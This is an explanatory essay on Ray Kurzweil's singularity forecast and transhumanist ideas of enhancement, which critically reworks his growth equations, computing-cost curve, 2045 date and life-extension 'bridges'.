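# Ray Kurzweil's singularity thesis and transhumanist ideas of human enhancement

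## Who Kurzweil is, and what "singularity" and "transhumanism" mean

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who argues that technology improves at an accelerating rate and that people will soon merge with the machines they build. He has published versions of this argument since the 1990s and repeated it in an October 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which MIT News reported in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. He told the audience that by roughly 2032, scientific progress will give people back a full year of life for each year they live. He said that by 2045, people will have "fully merged with AI" and their intelligence will have grown a millionfold, which he calls the singularity. These predictions rest on an earlier one, that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, and on what he calls the law of accelerating returns,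 the claim that each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next.

The 2032 threshold is usually called longevity escape velocity. A woman of 70 might expect to live another 15 years. Normally, a year later she could expect a little over 14. At escape velocity, medicine improves enough during that year that she can still expect 15, and past it she can expect more. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that Kurzweil, now 78, keeps to a date of about 2032 but does not expect immortality, since people would still die of accidents, violence and infections. At MIT he added that the gains would start with the people most diligent about their health, so even by his account only some people would reach escape velocity by 2032.

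Kurzweil was an inventor long before he was a forecaster. He was born in New York in 1948 to a family that had fled the Nazis, and says he had decided to become an inventor by about the age of seven. He studied computer science and literature at MIT, graduating in 1970. In 1974 he founded a company that wrote the first program able to read print in any ordinary typeface; earlier scanners could read only a few. He used the program in a reading machine for blind people, which he unveiled in January 1976. The machine covered a tabletop and read pages aloud. The musician Stevie Wonder became its first regular customer, and a conversation with Wonder in 1982 led Kurzweil to develop musical instruments. His K250 synthesizer of 1984 imitated a grand piano, though some reviewers doubted his company's claim that musicians could not tell the two apart. A speech recognition program followed in 1987.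 Google hired him in December 2012 to work on getting computers to understand language, and he recently became chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics firm he co-founded.

Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of his work as an inventor. He has said that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, meaning that the device works but the other things it needs do not exist yet. This gave him a practical reason to project where technology would be in five or ten years, and he also forecast much further ahead. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) combines a history of artificial intelligence with forecasts. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) traces long-term trends through both biological evolution and technology. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the main statement of his thesis and made the dates 2029 and 2045 famous. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) presents his theory that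 the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is a hierarchy of pattern recognizers that engineers could copy. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates.

### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. The function 1/x has one at zero. Its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and at zero it has no value. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam was writing for mathematicians, who would have known that "essential" is also a technical term. Close to an essential singularity, a function takes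 on almost every possible value, so it does not settle towards anything, not even infinity.

That one sentence, Ulam's paraphrase, is the only record. It immediately follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. It does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on the theory of computing.

The argument about machines came from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that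 it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often leave out this condition. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) leaves it out, though it is the fullest short account of the movement and was written by a philosopher who helped to found part of it.

In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought it more likely than not to arrive before the year 2000. His argument implies that machines would keep improving but not how fast, and this gap affects every later argument built on it. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, by more than the added intelligence makes up for, progress slows and there is no intelligence explosion. A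 machine that only equals an ordinary person, or even an expert, would not meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence, whereas Kurzweil's 2029 milestone is about matching people.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used Ulam's word for Good's idea in a magazine column in 1983 and in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986. He later presented the version that most subsequent writers cite at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the event by its cause, the creation of intelligence greater than ours, in computers or by some other route. Vinge thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

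Vinge kept the word "singularity" because he thought prediction fails at that point. He expected that people would be no more able to understand whatever came next than an animal is able to understand people. He had noticed the problem in his work as a science fiction writer. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their extrapolations reached it in the near future.

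Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life beyond present understanding. Vinge names a cause and says we cannot predict what follows it, whereas Kurzweil extends a growth curve past 2045 and describes much of what he expects to happen. His prediction that intelligence in this period will be a million times greater is hard to reconcile with the claim that the period is beyond understanding, unless "beyond understanding" means something fairly mild. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is finite on every date, so an exponential curve has no singularity in Ulam's original sense, and Kurzweil is using the word as a metaphor.

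In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that we are now in the singularity, but described it as a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. In October the economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with a subtitle placing superhuman AI, like fusion power, twenty years away. The two men disagree about AI, but they also use "singularity" in different senses. By Kurzweil's own test the singularity has not arrived, because the merger, which he expects to begin in the 2030s and be complete by 2045, has not begun.

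### Transhumanism and enhancement

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits of the human body and mind, including ageing. The name is older than the movement. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed it for the belief that the human species as a whole can transcend itself, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The passage appears in Huxley's essay *Transhumanism*, first published in 1957 and reprinted in 2015, although Bostrom, quoting it second-hand, dates it to a 1927 book.

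Huxley's essay involves much less technology than Kurzweil's writing, and no implants or drugs. Huxley thought most people live far below their capacity. His remedies were education, a better social environment and training in what he called techniques of spiritual development. He asked why people who can learn tennis could not also learn mystical ecstasy. He expected "a new kind of existence", as different from present life as present life is from Peking man's, but he wanted people to reach it by realizing possibilities that human nature already has.

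The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who taught at the New School for Social Research in New York in the 1960s, brought technology into transhumanism. He later changed his name to FM-2030 because, according to the website Critical Posthumanism, he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. He used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, someone on the way to becoming posthuman. A posthuman is a being descended from humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. His 1989 book listed the signs of a transhuman, which included prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, constant travel, androgyny and a lack of religious belief. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever explained why a person who has plastic surgery and flies often is closer to being posthuman than anyone else.

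Max More began to set out transhumanism as a philosophy in 1990. He had moved from Britain to California and changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. He and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. The principles of More's version of transhumanism, extropianism, included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that good order arises without anyone directing it. He later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". Many people first met these ideas on the institute's email list, where Bostrom and others debated them.

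In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to include people of all political views and to be academically respectable, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier groups. One of its founding texts was *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues. Its twenty-two signatories, among them More and Bostrom, looked forward to redesigning the human condition, including the inevitability of ageing, and claimed a moral right to extend one's mental and physical capacities "for those who so wish". They also cared about the well-being of animals and any future artificial minds. Later revisions made the opening more cautious. In the 2002 version, humanity "will be radically changed by technology". In the version the association adopted in 2009, when it was called Humanity+, humanity "stands to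 be profoundly affected".

Bostrom (1998) observed in *What Is Transhumanism?* that most political programmes treat wealth, tools and culture as adjustable and human nature as fixed. Transhumanists propose to change human nature as well.

Philosophers and doctors call such changes enhancement, as opposed to therapy. Therapy brings a person back toward the normal range after disease or injury, while enhancement raises a capacity above that range. The same drug can do either. One that improves memory is therapy for a patient with dementia and enhancement for a healthy student. Bostrom considers this distinction one of the main points of dispute, because the people he calls bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to expand human capacities, accept medicine in general but tend to object where it goes beyond therapy.

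Treatments for ageing are hard to classify as either therapy or enhancement. Heart disease and dementia are diseases, so treating them is clearly therapy. But a frail heart is normal at 95, and a doctor who restores it to the condition of a 30-year-old's makes the patient far healthier than is normal for that age. Doing the same for every organ, repeatedly, would produce a longer life than any human has ever had, yet no single treatment would mark the point where therapy became enhancement. Current research can proceed without settling the question because, as Gefen notes, many of the trials target particular age-related diseases rather than general rejuvenation. The question is unavoidable for Kurzweil's 2032 claim, and the millionfold increase in intelligence he predicts for 2045 is enhancement on any definition.

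### A forecast and a view about what is desirable

The singularity is a forecast, to which Kurzweil attaches a date, while transhumanism is a view about what is desirable. When Bostrom announced the *Transhumanist Declaration* by email in April 1998, he gave the one-sentence definition he had been using, that we "can and should" use technology to overcome our biological limitations. "Can" means that this is possible, but the definition sets no date and does not require a superintelligent machine. Seven years later he wrote that transhumanism does not depend on such radical technologies, because genetic screening of embryos, drugs for mood and concentration, and better prosthetics already offer plenty of ways to pursue it. He added that transhumanists disagree about whether a singularity is likely.

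A person can accept the singularity forecast or the goal of human enhancement without accepting the other. Kurzweil accepts both. Max More and many other transhumanists want enhancement but doubt the forecast. Vinge's position in 1993 was close to the reverse. He thought the singularity was all but unavoidable if it was possible at all, but he listed human extinction among the outcomes and admitted that he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes the attempt to upgrade humans into gods as humanity's likely next project, without recommending it. Bioconservatives such as the ethicist Leon Kass and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama reject the goal of enhancement, and Bostrom reads them as worrying more that the technology might succeed than that it might fail. Sceptics such as Quiggin reject the forecast,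 but they can do so without taking a view on whether a life of 200 years would be worth having.

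## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and how he gets to 2045

Kurzweil derives his date for the singularity from a calculation about computer hardware, which rests on a general theory of how technology develops. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) is the fullest short statement of that theory. It treats biology and technology as one continuous evolutionary process, in which each stage uses methods supplied by the one before. The first steps of life took billions of years. DNA then provided a digital record of evolution's results, and later experiments went faster. Once the Cambrian explosion had settled the basic body plans of animals, organs such as the brain could evolve quickly. A species with a capable brain and a thumb began to make tools, and people now use computers to design the next generation of computers.

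From this feedback he draws his central claim that the rate of progress rises exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time, for instance by doubling every year. He adds a second feedback: when a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by the time of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). As a result, he argues, the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

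Kurzweil thinks most people miss the acceleration because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they expect the pace of the last few years to continue. One of his examples is the Human Genome Project. In 1990, researchers had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and sceptical biochemists expected the whole job to take a century or more. It took about fifteen years. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years, but if output doubled every year, the genome would be finished in the fourteenth year.

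He also charted evolution in the 2005 book, plotting milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. One axis shows how long before the present each milestone occurred, and the other shows the wait until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, and they still do when he combines fifteen different lists of milestones. Complex cells followed the origin of life by two billion years, and the Web followed the personal computer by fourteen years. In both cases the wait was about half the time from the earlier event to the present. If every wait is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present, the waits shrink to zero at the present day. That acceleration is faster than any exponential, and the pattern gives no forecast beyond the present.

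### Many short-lived technologies, one lasting exponential

Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth stops for any particular technology. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, with growth that is slow at first, then fast, then flat as the method nears its limit. One example is Moore's law, the observation by the chip pioneer Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He expects the growth of computing as a whole to continue because engineers switch to a new paradigm when the old one reaches its limit.

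Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much speed $1,000 bought after adjusting for inflation. They span five paradigms: the electromechanical machines that tabulated the 1890 US census, the relay machines of the Second World War, vacuum-tube computers such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the transistor machines of the first space launches, and finally chips. Exponential improvement therefore began decades before anyone made a chip, and Moore's law describes only the latest stretch. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

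Kurzweil's chart helps him answer the argument that industry planning explains the trend. Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, had described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals", meaning that chip makers doubled their output of transistors because they had all planned to. But no industry plan connected the census tabulators to the vacuum-tube computers, so planning cannot explain the whole trend.

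It is less clear why the trend should count as a law. In *Questions and Answers*, a text that accompanied the 2005 book, Kurzweil compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He argues that the overall power of computing is likewise predictable, even though the fate of any one company or project is not. But physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of an enormous number of molecules. The computing record contains four changes of paradigm, and no similar derivation shows that the next one must arrive on time.

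Whether a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on timing. If each new technology ends up a thousand times better than the last and takes twenty years to get there, the chain grows a thousandfold every twenty years, which is exponential. If each technology takes twice as long as the one before, the chain keeps climbing but falls increasingly far behind an exponential. In 2001 Kurzweil thought it was obvious that the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, because chips were flat and the brain is three-dimensional. He also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as candidates. That is a reason to expect some successor to the flat chip, but it gives little indication of how soon one would arrive or how much better it would be.

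Critics also objected that exponential growth always runs out of resources. Rabbits in Australia, for example, multiplied rapidly until food and space became short. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that do not run short in this way. One is the "order" it has already built up, which he defines as how well its information fits a purpose, and each stage leaves better tools for the next. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which means mutations in biology, and human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but says we will not approach that limit this century.

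This is a good answer for ideas, since copying a design does not use it up the way rabbits use up grass. It works less well for money, because Kurzweil's second exponential needs spending on computing to keep rising, and that spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.

Human thinking might be another limit, since people can only follow so much change. Kurzweil agrees that unenhanced people will fall behind. He asks what a thousand scientists could do if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thought a thousand times faster, so that a calendar year was like a millennium to them. He suggests they would first make themselves even more intelligent. The law therefore depends on machine intelligence, inside people's heads or outside them, to continue once ordinary researchers can no longer keep up.

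### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil often says that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows from his claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Let one calendar year in 2000 produce one year of progress. A calendar year then produces two by 2010, four by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. If we count each decade at the rate it reaches at its close, the century adds up to

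10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This is too high even on his own assumption, because the rate is lower than that for nearly all of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is (10 / ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

Several of his other figures suggest that he counted each decade at its closing rate. He says that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years. At closing rates, the first decade gives 20 years of progress, the second gives 40, and five more years at a rate of eight give another 40, for a total of 100. Smooth growth would take about 30 years to reach that total. He also puts the whole twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, which matches the closing-rate total, whereas smooth growth gives 14. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a public talk, Kurzweil (2005) said that the next 90 years would bring 10,000 years' worth of change,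 and nine decades at closing rates come to 10,220.

An overcount of about 40 per cent matters little compared with the assumption of doubling itself. It is hard to say what doubles. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post that calls the 20,000-year claim "wildly wrong", starts by saying it is unclear what Kurzweil means by progress, and settles on something to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being. None of these has an agreed unit of measurement. Running the doubling backwards also implies, oddly, that everything people achieved before 1900, including writing, printing and the steam engine, amounts to about a week of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil can avoid this result because he says that the acceleration has itself accelerated, so doublings took longer in the past. But then a doubling every decade describes only the period around 2000, and the 20,000-year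 figure depends on holding that rate fixed for a century.

### The equations

The date of 2045 depends on the price-performance of computers rather than on this general rate of progress. Price-performance is the number of calculations per second (cps) that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil offers a small mathematical model of why it should grow as it does.

Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the world's stock of knowledge about building computers, and t time. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

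V = c₁W

He also assumes that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have:

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at t = 0. Since V is proportional to W, computing power also grows exponentially.

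This gives a constant doubling time, whereas Kurzweil's data showed the doubling time getting shorter. He therefore brings in N, the amount people spend on computing, and lets it grow exponentially at a rate a. Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total amount of computing in use, which is N times V. With the constants gathered into one number k, the equation becomes

dW/dt = k e^(at) W

Dividing by W shows that the growth rate is k e^(at), so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The solution is

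W = W₀ exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

with one exponential inside the exponent of another. This is a true double exponential.

The formula Kurzweil printed in 2001, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), grows much more slowly than the double exponential he called it. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). This is faster than an ordinary exponential, but its exponent grows only as t², while the exponent of a double exponential itself grows exponentially, for example as 2^t. When t is 20, t² is 400 and 2^t is over a million. The mistake does not affect Kurzweil's dates, which come from a curve he fitted to the data separately. He redid the derivation with differential equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, and got the right form.

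Kurzweil's model depends heavily on the assumption that V is proportional to W. He calls this conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design, for example, each speed up a computer by some factor, and the two factors multiply. But building this into the model would produce a different kind of curve. The roboticist Hans Moravec experimented with stronger feedback in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He found that progress is exponential when V equals W, but that when V equals W², knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

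Kurzweil goes through similar equations in his appendix and rejects those in which knowledge becomes infinite, which he finds hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He says the data fit a double exponential. He also derives that curve from the value of networks. If each user gains in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size, he argues, a network of n users is worth about n × log(n). Adding a term of this form to the growth of knowledge produces a double exponential.

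With weaker feedback, growth is slower than exponential. If V grows only as the square root of W, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find, then knowledge grows roughly as t², and its doubling time keeps getting longer. Better tools help to make better tools in all of these cases, so we cannot predict the curve from that feedback alone, and Kurzweil has to rely on his data. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also fails to establish which curve to expect.

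His own figures also fit poorly with the model's treatment of spending. In his equations, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. Between the early twentieth century and 2001, the doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate tripled, and the model implies that spending tripled too. But spending grew from almost nothing to a trillion dollars a year, so it must have raised the growth rate far less than the model assumes.

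### The fitted curve and the capacity of a brain

The curve Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century machines is

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the inner exponent is zero, so the formula gives 10^(6 − 11), or 10^−5, calculations per second per $1,000. At that rate, $1,000 of machinery would perform one calculation every 28 hours. After that, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 each century.

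| Year | cps for $1,000 | Doubling time | In human brains of 10^16 cps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years | almost nothing |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months | one four-millionth |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months | 1 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months | 240 million |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months | 14 billion |

From 2000 onward, the numbers are for a different kind of calculation, the simple sums of neural networks, which Kurzweil assumed would make up most of what computers did. He took these sums to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary calculations, a difference he reckoned was worth about six years of progress.

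To turn these figures into dates for human-level hardware, he needed an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 cps. In 2005 he lowered this to 10^16 cps, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each brain region does without copying every detail. He noted that some other estimates were a hundred times lower, and put a full simulation of every neuron and connection at about 10^19 cps.

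The choice of estimate for the brain makes little difference to his dates. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys 10^14 calculations per second in 2017, 10^16 in 2023 and 10^19 in 2031 or 2032, so a disagreement by a factor of 100,000 moves the milestone by about fifteen years. Kurzweil makes this point himself, and it reasonably answers objections to his figure for the brain, but it depends on the curve being right. He also says that hardware is not enough and that machines will need the software of intelligence, which he expected to come from reverse-engineering the brain by the mid-2020s.

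### From hardware to 2045

A computer that matches one brain for $1,000 is only an early milestone. To reach the singularity, Kurzweil compares the total capacity of the computing hardware that people make in a year with that of all human brains. He rounds the population up to 10 billion, or 10^10. At 10^16 cps per brain, the total is 10^10 × 10^16 = 10^26 cps.

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the rest of the argument from the book. Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, and that people will be spending at least a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new hardware will provide at least 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps, as much as all of humanity. He does not call this the singularity, because he thinks it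 will not yet have expanded our intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he says, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps. The same trillion dollars will then buy 10^35 cps a year, a billion times the capacity of the human race, and he sets the date of the singularity at 2045.

Kurzweil's figure of a billion is therefore the number of $1,000 lots in a trillion dollars. Hardware reaches a billion times humanity's computing power in the year when $1,000 buys as much computing as the whole human race, and Kurzweil puts that year at around 2049 in his own appendix. On his curve, the hardware made in 2045 is about 24 million times as powerful as humanity. The four-year gap is small for a forecast made forty years ahead, but it shows that he chose 2045 as a rounded date rather than calculating it from a formula.

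AI Impacts objects that nothing singles out this threshold. It is unclear why adding a whole humanity's worth of thinking every year in the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption, though the billionfold level might serve as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should surely have happened. AI Impacts also notes some smaller gaps. Kurzweil counts the hardware made each year when he should count all the hardware in use, although the two will be close if computers last only a few years. He lists advantages that machines have over brains, such as accuracy, without showing that machines come out ahead overall. And he says that software will develop quickly without comparing its speed of development to that of hardware, so the software might not be ready in time.

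The objection about the threshold is hard to avoid because an exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee of the curve", where growth turns from barely noticeable to explosive, but on a graph of a pure exponential the knee moves when you change the scale of the vertical axis. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee. In March 2025 he told an audience in Barcelona, "We're at the knee of the curve", according to *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of transcripts of his recent appearances. Both statements can be true, since someone living on an exponential can say the same in any year. He has to bring in a threshold from outside the curve to pick a date.

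In October 2024, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, a friend of Kurzweil's, asked him why the singularity should take until 2045 if machines reach human level by 2029 and keep doubling. Kurzweil answered that the machines of the 2030s will seem remarkable but will be like having more humans, which amplifies us without being a singularity. He said the singularity will come when we merge with AI and expand our own intelligence a millionfold, which is so far beyond us that we cannot say what it will be like. He also rejected the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion and said that progress would stay exponential. His answer explains what he thinks will be missing in the 2030s, but not why it should take until 2045.

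### From a billionfold to a millionfold

The number in the answer to Diamandis differs from the one in the 2005 book and measures something else. In 2005 Kurzweil said that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. That prediction concerns what machines will be able to do, whether or not anyone merges with them. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a later version in which we increase our own intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that by 2045 we would multiply our intelligence "many millions fold".

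Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, follows the lower figure. He expects the nonbiological parts of our minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts when brains first connect to the cloud in the 2030s. He then expects us to extend our minds "many millions-fold by 2045". In 2025 he said "a millionfold", both in Barcelona and, according to MIT News, in his October lecture. In January 2026 he reportedly said a thousandfold, which would be closer to the book's figure for the 2030s.

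A millionfold gain for every person is a thousand times smaller than a billionfold gain for humanity as a whole, yet the date is still 2045. The gain is also less clearly defined. A billionfold increase in calculations per second can be measured, but intelligence has no comparable unit, and nobody knows how much more intelligent a person would become with a million times more computing power. In the introduction to the 2024 book, Kurzweil treats a gain in computing power as if it were a gain in intelligence.

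Kurzweil's claims for the law have also become more modest. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology and to any true evolutionary process, and he stressed the double exponential. In 2024 he states it for information technologies such as computing. He describes his chart of price-performance as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means a single exponential. He gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, compared with the eleven months his 2001 curve predicted for that date.

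That difference would have greatly affected the original calculation. Going from 10^16 to 10^26 cps for $1,000 takes about 33 doublings. At the slower rate Kurzweil now reports, one doubling every sixteen months, that would take 44 years. Even if $1,000 had bought one brain's worth of computing in 2023, as he forecast, the billionfold threshold would not arrive until around 2067. A millionfold increase needs only 20 doublings, or just under 27 years, so $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a million brains around 2050, much closer to 2045.

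## Kurzweil's plan for the human body and mind

Kurzweil connects cheaper computing to better health by arguing that medicine is becoming an information technology. Researchers used to find drugs by trying substances until one did more good than harm. In *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he compares this to early humans finding rocks that happened to work as tools. Biologists can now trace the chemical steps that lead to a disease and design a drug to block one of them. They can also use RNA interference to switch off a chosen gene by intercepting the message that carries its instructions. Kurzweil mentions mice in which researchers had blocked a gene that makes fat cells hold on to calories. The mice ate a lot, stayed thin and lived 20 per cent longer.

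Once biology is a matter of reading and rewriting information, he expects it to improve at the pace of computing. Reading one letter of DNA cost ten dollars in 1990 and about a penny in 2005. Scientists sequenced the SARS virus in 31 days, whereas HIV had taken them years. (He put it at fourteen years in 2005, but at five in an interview with Kushner (2009), in *When Humans & Machines Merge*.)

These figures measure how fast people can read biology, not how fast they can cure disease. A new drug still has to work in a body, and faster computers don't make patients sicken or recover any faster. Kurzweil proposes replacing the patients with simulations. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), an extract from his latest book, he predicts that by the end of the 2020s biological simulators will produce some key safety and efficacy data in hours rather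 than years. A simulated trial could also include far more patients, with more combinations of illnesses, than a real one. He concedes that a simulation might miss something and pass a dangerous drug as safe, and he expects bureaucratic resistance. Without simulated trials, the pace of clinical testing could still hold medicine back even if its tools improved exponentially.

### The four bridges

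Kurzweil and the doctor Terry Grossman divide the route to a very long life into "bridges", each of which only has to keep a person alive until the next is ready. In TIME's *An Interview With Ray Kurzweil* (2010), Kurzweil described three, and by 2024 there was a fourth.

| Bridge | Means | Date given in 2005 | Date given in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Diet, lifestyle, supplements | Now | Now |
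| Two | Biotechnology, later combined with AI | Peak in the 2010s | The 2020s |
| Three | Medical nanorobots | Maturity in the 2020s | The 2030s |
| Four | A backup of the mind | Not yet a bridge | Mid-2040s |

In another extract from the 2024 book, Freethink's *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, Kurzweil says that healthy living alone can only "delay the inevitable". American life expectancy at birth rose by about ten years between 1880 and 1900 but by only two between 1980 and 2000. He attributes the slowdown to medicine's shift from infections to the chronic diseases of old age. Biotechnology and AI are supposed to defeat those diseases, or at least hold them off for long enough.

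The third bridge goes beyond ordinary medicine by using nanorobots, machines about the size of a blood cell that would travel in the bloodstream, destroy germs, clear debris and correct errors in DNA. Kurzweil argues that evolution left our natural defences incomplete. If early humans had children young and died in their twenties, natural selection would not have favoured protection against cancer or dementia. He also points out that most major organs, apart from the heart and brain, work by adding substances to the blood or removing them. Nanorobots that monitored the blood and adjusted its insulin, oxygen or hormones could therefore assist an organ or replace it.

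The same robots could treat a patient with diabetes and give a healthy person abilities that no human has had. Kurzweil likes a conceptual design for artificial red blood cells by the nanotechnology theorist Rob Freitas. He says someone who replaced a tenth of their red cells with these could sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for four hours without taking a breath. He calls the rebuilt body "version 2.0".

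The fourth bridge follows from linking the brain to computers. Kurzweil expects the digital part of a person's thinking to become powerful enough to model the biological part completely, so that the whole could be backed up. In 2005 he described a more direct method, in which billions of nanorobots scan the brain from inside its capillaries. He has also considered how someone with many backups could choose to die. Letting people delete their own files would allow criminals to trick or force them into doing it, but preventing them would take away an important freedom. He hopes for safeguards like those that have protected nuclear weapons.

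Between 2005 and 2024, Kurzweil postponed his dates for biotechnology and nanorobots by about a decade each but kept 2045 as the date for a complete merger. That leaves roughly ten years less between the first medical nanorobots and the merger.

Kurzweil answers the objection that only the rich will benefit by pointing to mobile phones, which were once expensive and bad and are now cheap and good. In 2005 he said that this progression took about ten years and would take only two or three by 2025. Phones became cheap largely because chips did, so the comparison works for the cost of computation in a treatment, but less well for the cost of manufacturing or a doctor's time.

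### Kurzweil's pills and his father

Kurzweil has acted on this plan for decades. His father Fredric, a conductor who had escaped from Vienna on a visa sponsored by a philanthropist (WYSU, 2023), developed heart disease when Ray was fifteen and died seven years later, aged 58. A few days before turning 58 himself, Kurzweil told Brown in an interview in *Mavericks of Medicine* that he had sensed "a dark cloud" over his future because he had probably inherited the condition.

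His response was the first bridge, which he pursued with unusual thoroughness. At the time of *Fantastic Voyage*, his first book with Grossman, he was taking 250 pills a day and spending a day each week at a clinic for intravenous vitamins, acupuncture and chelation, a treatment that removes metals from the blood. Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of unproven treatments, cites the regimen as an example of the nonsense written about longevity. By 2009 he was taking 150 pills a day, by Kushner's count, some from a line of supplements that he and Grossman sell. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's What Futurist Ray Kurzweil Is Ingesting*, he was down to about 100 at the age of 67 and estimated that his biological age was in the late forties. He had told Kushner that in fifteen years, at 75, he expected to be biologically 40. *Machines of Loving Grace* remarks that this does not seem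 to have happened.

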